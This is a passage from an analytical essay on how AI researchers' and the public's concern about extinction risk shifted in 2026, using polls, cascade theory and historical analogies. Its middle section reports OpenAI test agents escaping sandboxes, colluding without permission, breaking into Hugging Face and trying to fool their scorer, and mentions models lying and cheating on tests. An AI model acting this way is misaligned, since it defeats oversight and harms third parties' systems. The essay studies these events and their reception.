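In Granovetter's chain, the first person to speak loses the most. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, so he left about two months too early to get any. Giving up the shares also made him more believable, since he could not profit from making Anthropic's models sound powerful.

The people who agreed with him risked less. More than 500 of Anthropic's staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, with Amodei's name near the top. Ghaffary also notes that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. An employee who says "more than 10 per cent" is hardly contradicting Amodei, although Hubinger meant the death of all humans and Amodei's phrase is vaguer.

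Speaking out was much harder for Leike's former colleagues. In the week he resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing staff to criticise the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after the report. The terms may help explain why so few people backed Leike in public, but not why Sharma's warning had little effect, since Sharma worked at Anthropic, under the same chief executive as Hubinger.

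Speaking openly about AI safety can also become riskier again. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #189* that OpenAI fired three safety employees in October 2026. Even if the firings were unrelated to anything the three had said, other employees may conclude that speaking out could get them fired.

### A receptive public

Lichtenberg's own explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry. Three polling and tracking organisations found that a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By the time Coxon resigned, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing.

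People dislike data centres for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as electricity prices, which worried 77 per cent of respondents in the same survey. Anger about bills could still have made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. But the two earlier resignations suggest that public mood alone is not enough. Sharma's resignation in February 2026 reached about a sixth of the audience that Leike's did in May 2024, even though the public had become more hostile to the industry. Leike was better known and left amid a very public dispute at OpenAI, so this comparison does not rule out public mood as a cause.

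Fear of extinction was also common before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a Public First poll for Politico, taken from 13 to 15 September 2026, 63 per cent of 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk of this. SmarterArticles concludes that the week of Coxon's resignation raised the number, but the pollsters asked different questions. People can see a moderate risk of extinction and still think it unlikely, so the second figure would probably have been higher even if nobody had changed their mind.

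SmarterArticles also argues that people who say they fear extinction rarely act on it, citing the largest AI safety protest, which drew around 300 people in London. The protest took place in February, so it cannot show how people behaved after September. It does fit the pattern that people agree with alarming statements in polls long before they act on them.

### Incidents, publicity and luck

Lambert thinks two events made people more receptive than they had been to earlier warnings. One was the July breach of Hugging Face, which Coxon called a warning shot. The other was OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. According to Klainerman, OpenAI announced it on the day Coxon resigned. Neither Leike nor Sharma could point to anything comparable, so recent events are one of the best candidates for what changed. They would also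 have affected researchers directly, whereas electricity bills are unlikely to make an engineer at Anthropic fear extinction.

Coxon also had help with publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread appeared, paddo reports, and three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day. Lambert sees normal, opportunistic use of the media and no sign of a conspiracy. Newsit's Greek profile *Τζέικομπ Κόξον* says that Coxon made the decision alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and that the reaction astonished him.

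Luck probably played a considerable part in the 169 million views, since good publicity does not guarantee an audience of that size. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured this kind of luck in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let more than 14,000 people download unknown songs and divided most of the participants among eight separate "worlds", where people could see only their own world's download counts. One song of middling quality finished first in one world and 40th out of 48 in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a few early downloads could make a large difference to the rest.

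If September 2026 could be repeated eight times, Coxon's thread might reach 5 million views in some of the repeats. Three things set Coxon apart from both Leike and Sharma: current colleagues confirmed his account, a majority of the public already opposed the industry's building plans, and AI models had recently broken into another company. One success and several failures are too few cases to determine how much each difference mattered, or whether any two would have been enough.

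### How independent were the insiders?

Readers who heard one insider after another agree with Coxon may have taken them for independent witnesses, but the insiders were less independent than they seemed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) mentions, for example, that Christiano wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. The essay that Huxiu translated goes further and claims that the people who assess the danger and the people they assess belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. The essay offers no easy way to check that number, but Lambert, who is much less hostile, also thinks that life inside the companies distorts their employees' judgement, and he describes a "religious energy" there, especially at Anthropic.

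If researchers in such a circle formed their views by listening to each other, their agreement is partly an information cascade, and six people saying "above 10 per cent" may be little stronger evidence than one or two saying it. But they have access to models and test results that outsiders lack, so the circle's closeness is a reason to ask each of them for evidence rather than assume they have none.

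People outside the circle gave much lower numbers. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for the chance that AI would cause a disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity. The median expert answered 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100, according to Insider.gr, relaying Bloomberg. Experienced forecasters gave less than half the experts' figure for 2100. Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years is at least five times the median expert's for the next 24, and it is for a worse outcome. These experts answered before the July breach and may since have raised their estimates. Still, somebody who followed the story only through the replies to Coxon would be badly misled about what experts in general believe.

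### Doomers and accelerationists

A sudden shift in opinion can also divide a field. People who expect AI to end in catastrophe are now called "doomers", and those who want to develop it as fast as possible are called "accelerationists". The labels make it easy to guess a person's whole set of opinions from one remark. Researchers who want better testing of dangerous models, or who think the extinction argument is weak, may keep quiet to avoid being labelled a doomer or an accelerationist.

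Reactions to Coxon soon divided along these lines. Newsit reports that supporters of rapid development saw his exit as part of an organised plan to impose regulation. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the technology blogger Nathan Hamiel called Coxon's claim preposterous and said he had been breathing the fumes of an "AI psychosis factory". Many critics on the left rejected the warning as another attempt by AI companies to frighten people, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. The article criticises this reaction as too easy, though it compares the insiders' probability estimates to late-night talk in a student dormitory.

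Some people took neither side. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his account of the companies plausible and disturbing. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security specialists wanted tighter oversight because of incidents that had already happened, but saw no need for panic. Positions like these are probably the easiest for an ML researcher to hold at work, but they attract far less attention than predictions of human extinction.

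Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, calls the events since September a preference cascade. By October he thought opponents were trying to stop it by attacking anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists, so that people would reject the concern because they disliked those who held it. He is committed to one side of the argument, so his account of the other side's motives needs some caution. Still, the tactic would make sense in Kuran's theory, because if agreeing with a warning marks a researcher as a member of an unpopular group, the penalty for agreeing rises and more people stay silent.

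### Earlier and possible later reversals

Acceptable opinion has already narrowed once. According to a Bloomberg account relayed by Insider.gr, after the alarm of 2023 the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before summer 2026. Models showed some worrying tendencies, such as scheming, but most attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* observes that chief executives who had announced plans to build superintelligence stopped talking about it when the politics changed, but did not change their research much.

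Researchers' private concern did not fall when public attention did. AI Impacts found slightly more concern among them in December 2024, while attention was low, than in 2023. A drop in attention, like a viral post, is weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

Another reversal could follow if the most frightening predictions fail. In November 2026, Mowshowitz warned that if the world still looks normal after 2027, some people will say that everyone who feared otherwise has been discredited, and will use this to dismiss AI safety altogether. In *AI #194*, he answers that a forecaster who gives an event a one-in-five chance is not proven wrong when it doesn't happen. That is correct, but only people who stated their odds can use this defense. Many people who saw Coxon's post will remember the phrase "by the end of the decade" without the "could" that qualified it.

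Bikhchandani and his co-authors would also expect beliefs copied from others to be fragile. People who know that a consensus rests on a few early opinions will abandon it when they see modest evidence against it. Researchers who became worried after studying the models themselves have a firmer basis for their view, and a quiet year would probably change it less.

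## Alarming events compared with gradual cultural change

Podcasts and conversations reach researchers a few at a time, while news of an accident can reach nearly all of them in the same week. Some people in AI safety have therefore hoped that a frightening but survivable incident would settle an argument that books and letters had not. A strong candidate for such an incident came in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company. Researchers spoke more openly that summer, but many of those who did had been worried for years, and private estimates of the danger had risen before the incident.

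### Focusing events and the people who explain them

Political scientists call a sudden event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. John Kingdon popularized the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how American officials come to take up some problems and ignore others. He thought most problems needed something to draw officials' attention to them, such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

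Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) narrowed the broad idea of a "focusing event" to events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time.

People still have to agree on what such an event means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated a policy field, and that interest groups often tried to widen or contain the issue. After an oil spill, environmental groups can quickly say what went wrong and which law would prevent another one, and oil companies can respond just as quickly. Few people campaign about hurricanes between storms, so fewer advocates are ready to use one when it happens. Visible damage is also harder to dispute. Photographs can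 show seabirds covered in oil, but after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the two sides could dispute whether anyone had been hurt.

In a later conference paper, Birkland writes that events give advocates rhetorical devices to argue more effectively for the changes they want. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* similarly describes how people use stories to capture an event's meaning and press for policies that would prevent another such event.

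A field's culture affects how its members interpret accidents, so it is misleading to treat alarming events and gradual cultural change simply as competing explanations. When an AI model escapes from a test, researchers who have spent years hearing about loss of control will probably see an early example of it, while those unfamiliar with the idea may see a badly configured server.

### The dispute over warning shots

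In AI safety, a "warning shot" is an alarming event, usually one in which an AI system does something visibly dangerous while there is still time to respond. LessWrong user lc (2022) expressed the hopeful view in the title *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*. According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, even catching a model clearly attempting to escape its security measures would be enough, since that would show impressive ability and unintended goals.

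Nate Soares disagreed that October in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), using the COVID-19 pandemic as his example. The pandemic killed millions of people and drew the world's attention to dangerous viruses, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few researchers do this work and little money depends on it. Soares saw little reason to expect governments to manage the harder case of AI, where companies have enormous sums at stake and the argument that their work could end in catastrophe is more abstract.

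Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought people would explain an alarming incident away. They argued this in *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that models had already lied, cheated on tests and tried to escape from laboratory settings, and that most people had shrugged. People could excuse each case because it happened only some of the time, the test was contrived, or the model was playing a role. Soares and Yudkowsky expected escape attempts to be old news by the time models tried harder.

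They also expected people to draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with an AI model's help, companies could say that the danger came from bad people and that the world needed better AI to defend itself. A machine clever enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would come from a weaker system, and people could treat it as a different problem.

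The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a similar point in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some of its users. In a passage quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, he wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible happened, people can disagree about whether an incident was a warning or a minor bug, since fixed.

One reply to Soares's 2022 post was that COVID-19 is a single example, and that governments did restrict chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer. Another reader answered that those cases were easier because few people badly wanted to keep the weapons or gases. A reply more relevant to ML researchers was that a warning shot might work without governments, by convincing people in the field that the risk is real. More of them might then work on it, and companies might find it harder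 to refuse safety measures. Soares's evidence from COVID-19 is mostly about governments, so it has little bearing on this possibility.

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* also presents a more optimistic view of governments, arguing that substantial regulation will probably come by default, so advocates should concentrate on making it sensible. *Preparing for a warning shot* takes a middle position. It argues that warning shots have become more likely than early writers assumed, but criticizes the almost complete lack of preparation for them.

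Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI accident could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if enough people in government were already prepared to propose one. They point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

A disaster can frighten researchers quickly, but fear does not help them work out whether the fault lay in the model's goals, the test environment or the person who used it. A three-hour interview or a book can explain how to tell these apart, which is a strong reason to value slow persuasion. But unlike a podcast, an accident reaches everyone in the field, and they all know that their colleagues have heard about it too, so nobody risks looking odd by bringing it up.

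### ChatGPT as an event

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release was sudden and widely noticed, but it demonstrated capability and involved no accident or victims. Under Birkland's definition, it counts as a focusing event only for people who saw it as a sign of greater harm to come.

The Soviet satellite Sputnik was a similar display of capability in 1957. *Warning shots* observes that Americans already knew about Soviet science, and the satellite showed them what those facts meant. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. But Sputnik made Americans want to build more rockets. Displays of capability tend to attract money and talent as well as fear, as ChatGPT did.

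AI Impacts surveyed researchers before the release, in the summer of 2022, and again after it, in October 2023. A later round in December 2024 came well before the incidents of 2026.

| Between surveys | What happened | Expected date of human-level machines | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 to October 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's warnings, two major open letters | 12 or 13 years earlier | 5% both times |
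| October 2023 to December 2024 | Better models, less public alarm | 5 years earlier | From 5% to 10% |

The break-in of July 2026 could not have doubled researchers' fear of extinction, because they had given their answers 19 months before it. AI Impacts did not publish the 10 per cent figure until September 2026, when the break-in was still in the news. ChatGPT is also unlikely to have quickly convinced large numbers of researchers that AI was much more dangerous, because the median had not moved by October 2023.

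The change in expected dates fits a display of capability better than it fits persuasion by safety advocates. Hinton and the open letters warned about danger, so if they had been the main influence, estimates of danger should have moved too. A chatbot that writes working code gives researchers direct evidence about how soon machines might do everything people can do, but only indirect evidence about whether those machines would be safe. The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, which probably lends some support to this explanation, because arguments about AI risk were already in print and no model had yet surprised the whole field at once.

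The survey results leave much uncertain. AI Impacts widened its sample in 2023, which could explain a little of the change in dates but is unlikely to explain a shift of 12 years. Because many people answer 5 or 10 per cent, the median might not reflect a modest rise in concern in 2023. Warnings may have raised some researchers' estimates while rebuttals by Ng and LeCun lowered others. Or ChatGPT may have had a delayed effect, leading researchers to take seriously an argument that they thought through only in 2024.

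No obvious event explains the rise recorded in December 2024. Models kept improving, debate continued, and new researchers joined the field. Any of these could account for the change, which was only a few percentage points when measured by the share of researchers giving at least 10 per cent. The rise shows that concern can grow without a dramatic accident. Gradual cultural change would produce this pattern in a survey, but so would gradual improvement in the models.

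### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, in environments meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of these environments, worked together without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that ML researchers use every day. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

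OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task over many steps. Roughly 1,200 of them, meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack.

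Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Instead of stopping, they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. The attack was pointless because they had already worked out answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical".

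Early reports wrongly said that the agents had wanted to steal the answers. Platformer admits in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that it repeated this mistake until METR's findings appeared. When employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in late July, the public account was therefore still partly wrong, and no one outside OpenAI knew how many agents had cooperated.

The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered mostly the week from 7 to 13 July and did not examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Platformer quotes their warning that they could not rule out having been misled by the OpenAI model they used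 for this.

A reader of OpenAI's report could conclude that the company was careless, or that models will go to alarming lengths whenever somebody is careless. The company says that an internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on those missed signs. OpenAI also says that it did not run its monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using by late August, improved with hindsight from the investigation, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

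### Did people explain it away?

Many people dismissed the break-in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes replies on the social network Bluesky that called it a marketing stunt, said that software has no intentions, or attributed it to hacker stories in the training data. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that opinion was split. The replies Platformer quotes came from members of the public, so they don't show how common such views were among ML researchers.

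Others accepted that the breach was serious and drew a lesson that suited them. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model, which anyone can download and run, to analyse the attack because the leading American models refused to help. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for defence. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* accuses Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, of using the break-in to advertise open models. It also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from the limited damage, and compares his reasoning to judging a hurricane by its first light rain.

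People who found the breach alarming responded just as quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and Common Dreams quoted an advocate who called the breach "a quintessential warning shot" and asked for regulation of the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) presented the breach and the employees' petition together to its 60,000 subscribers. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, was more careful. In a post that Astral Codex Ten reprints, he warned that people who said the breach proved alignment training does not work could end up looking foolish, because OpenAI might not have given some of these models any such training.

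*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post skeptical that a useful warning will come, lists the criteria an event would have to meet to produce an effective response. It does not cover the Hugging Face breach, but most of the criteria are easy to apply to it.

| Criterion | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| People feel it strongly | Weak. Nobody died and daily life went on |
| It happens suddenly | Yes for the public, though some OpenAI staff saw signs in May |
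| It surprises people | Yes for many, but safety researchers had predicted something like it |
| People blame AI | Yes. OpenAI confirmed it |
| People turn against further AI development | Mixed. Some wanted slower progress, others more open models |
| Somebody has a response ready | Partly. The employees' petition appeared a week later |

By this standard the breach was a mediocre warning shot, but it still had practical effects. OpenAI paused part of the training of models it planned to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold into late August. It says it did so partly because of the breach and partly because of the abilities of its next model. Soares may yet be right about governments, but OpenAI did not respond with "a collective shrug", the phrase he and Yudkowsky used for the reaction to earlier signs.

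### The summer of 2026 in order

Public warnings from inside AI companies had begun well before July. In February, Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported several departures over the previous few months, including Mrinank Sharma's.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Sharma leaves Anthropic and warns that the world is in peril |
| June | Anthropic argues that the world lacks the tools to slow automated AI research |
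| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents begin cooperating and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace |

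Only 53 days separate OpenAI's admission from Amodei's essay. Each event in the sequence may have led to the next. The events could also have come close together because people who had wanted to speak for years were waiting for a good moment, or because journalists had begun to report things they used to ignore. These explanations predict different things, so they can be tested against the evidence.

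### Did the breach change minds?

If the breach changed minds, some researchers who were unconcerned in June should have been worried by August. Several prominent people said the breach affected them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", according to a post quoted by Astral Codex Ten. It-daily's *Chinese Open Source Models* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the BBC the breach was "a wake up call", although he was talking about cyberattacks and did not mention extinction.

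The August reports had a separate effect. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* describes a growing number of influential people raising the alarm after the two investigations. Ajeya Cotra wrote that investigating the breach had changed her understanding of it, and that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was worried by how well the agents had cooperated. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no company had a robust solution and that Anthropic should act as if the breach had happened to it.

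These statements about what moved people sound sincere, but nearly all come from people who already took the danger seriously. Cotra had written one of the introductions to AI risk that ML researchers rated in 2022. Perez works on alignment, and Clark's company had warned about automated AI research in June. The breach may have made them more alarmed or more willing to say so, but it did not convert them. Stronger evidence of changed minds would be a group of researchers who had publicly dismissed the risk before July and retracted that view afterwards.

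*Pacing the Frontier* fits better with the idea that the breach prompted people to express views they already held. If the breach had persuaded the signatories of a new danger, they would probably have asked for stronger test environments or rules on reporting escapes. They instead asked for ways to slow automated AI research, a different problem that already troubled most of the researchers interviewed about it in 2025. The breach probably still helped to collect signatures, because it gave people a reason to sign that week and made it easier to raise the subject with a manager who had just read about the breach in the newspaper.

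Astral Codex Ten says it is hard to understand why the breach changed anyone's mind, since people familiar with AI risk should have expected something like it. Its explanation is that most people do not accept that an obvious problem will happen until it does. A researcher may agree for years that a model could escape from a test, but be persuaded to act on that belief only when one does.

The press had more to report after July, but some of what looked new was old. In September 2026, newspapers reported AI Impacts' survey answers from 2024. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic later found its models had broken into three organisations, starting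 as early as April. A newspaper reader who saw these stories together could easily think the incidents had all happened at once. But the more than 1,100 signatures were real, and journalists did not make OpenAI stop training. Press attention partly explains why outsiders thought the field had changed so suddenly, but it explains less of what people in the field did.

The evidence that the breach changed behaviour is therefore strongest at OpenAI, which names it as a reason. Among safety researchers, it seems mainly to have led people to voice existing views or hold them more strongly. Its effect on the thousands of ML researchers who work on neither safety nor the most advanced models is much harder to judge, because few of them make public statements.

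Surveys from before and after the July breach would be better evidence if they used the same questions. AI Impacts' latest survey round and the Cybernews poll of October 2026 fall on either side of the breach, but they are too different to measure its effect. In the spring of 2026, a Forecasting Research Institute panel estimated the chance of an AI disaster. The institute could make a better comparison by asking the same people the same question again, though their new answers would also reflect Coxon's resignation, new models and everything else that happened in between.

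A survey already under way when the news broke would come closest to isolating the breach's effect. Political scientists sometimes use such surveys to compare people who answered just before an unexpected event with people who answered just after it. If AI Impacts had been collecting answers on 21 July, the two groups would have differed little except in what they had read that week, provided the news did not affect who replied.

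### A moratorium without an accident

Biologists have shown that a field can restrain itself before anything goes wrong. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into bacteria that live in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg put the experiment off. Two years later, Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier way to join pieces of DNA from different species and copy them in bacteria. Attendees asked the conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to write to the National Academy of Sciences about possible dangers, and the journal *Science* published the letter.

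In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues used the same journal to ask scientists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. They acknowledged that they were worried about potential risks and had few data on actual ones. Berg later recalled that researchers universally observed the pause. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for experiments they judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines the following year.

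The biologists paused in 1974 without an accident to force them or a single known victim. The closest thing to a focusing event was Boyer's announcement, which was a display of capability. In Soares's example, governments failed to agree on a ban on gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed millions. Together, the two cases suggest that visible harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint.

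The comparison makes restraint in AI research look somewhat easier than it probably is. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public grants, and there was not yet a biotechnology industry with investors to satisfy. Berg was asking colleagues to wait only months, and the NIH could later withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The warnings also spread by telephone, at conferences and in journals before they reached the general public, so they are much stronger evidence for the influence of respected colleagues than for that of popular media.

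### A film about nuclear war and two reactor accidents

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. William Adams and colleagues surveyed people shortly before and after the broadcast. In *Before and After The Day After* (1986), they reported almost no change in opinion. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also used interviews from before and after the broadcast, and in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985) they found at most modest effects on views about policy.

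Opinion may have changed little partly because most Americans already dreaded nuclear war, and polls had found large majorities in favour of a freeze on nuclear weapons. Secretary of State George Shultz also appeared on the same channel straight after the film to give the government's interpretation, which was that the film showed why American policy aimed to prevent such a war.

President Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, before it aired and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Some historians connect the film to his later interest in arms control, but he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, so here too it is hard to tell whether the film changed his beliefs or led him to act on ones he already held.

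The accident at Three Mile Island had a clearer effect on public opinion, though on a different question, nuclear power. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed decades of polls in *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994). Support for building more reactors fell after the accident in March 1979, and by the early 1980s most Americans were opposed. Opposition grew again after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. Support had been weakening before 1979, and American utilities had nearly stopped ordering new reactors, so the accident sped up an existing decline.

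Popular culture had also prepared people for the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in American cinemas 12 days earlier. We can't know how much the film influenced how people understood the news, but few accidents have happened so soon after a film that offered a way to explain them.

The Three Mile Island accident caused no immediate deaths. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained that it had a huge effect because it seemed to show that experts did not fully understand a technology that could do far worse. An event can therefore serve as a warning without causing great harm. The Hugging Face breach also did little lasting damage, and it frightened people mainly because of what it suggested about more capable models.

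Experts may react to an accident differently from the public. Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter surveyed American scientists in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, and found that about nine in ten wanted to continue developing nuclear power. They had not surveyed the same scientists before the accident, so their results cannot show how many had changed their minds. The results do show that most scientists can continue to support a technology after an accident turns the public against it.
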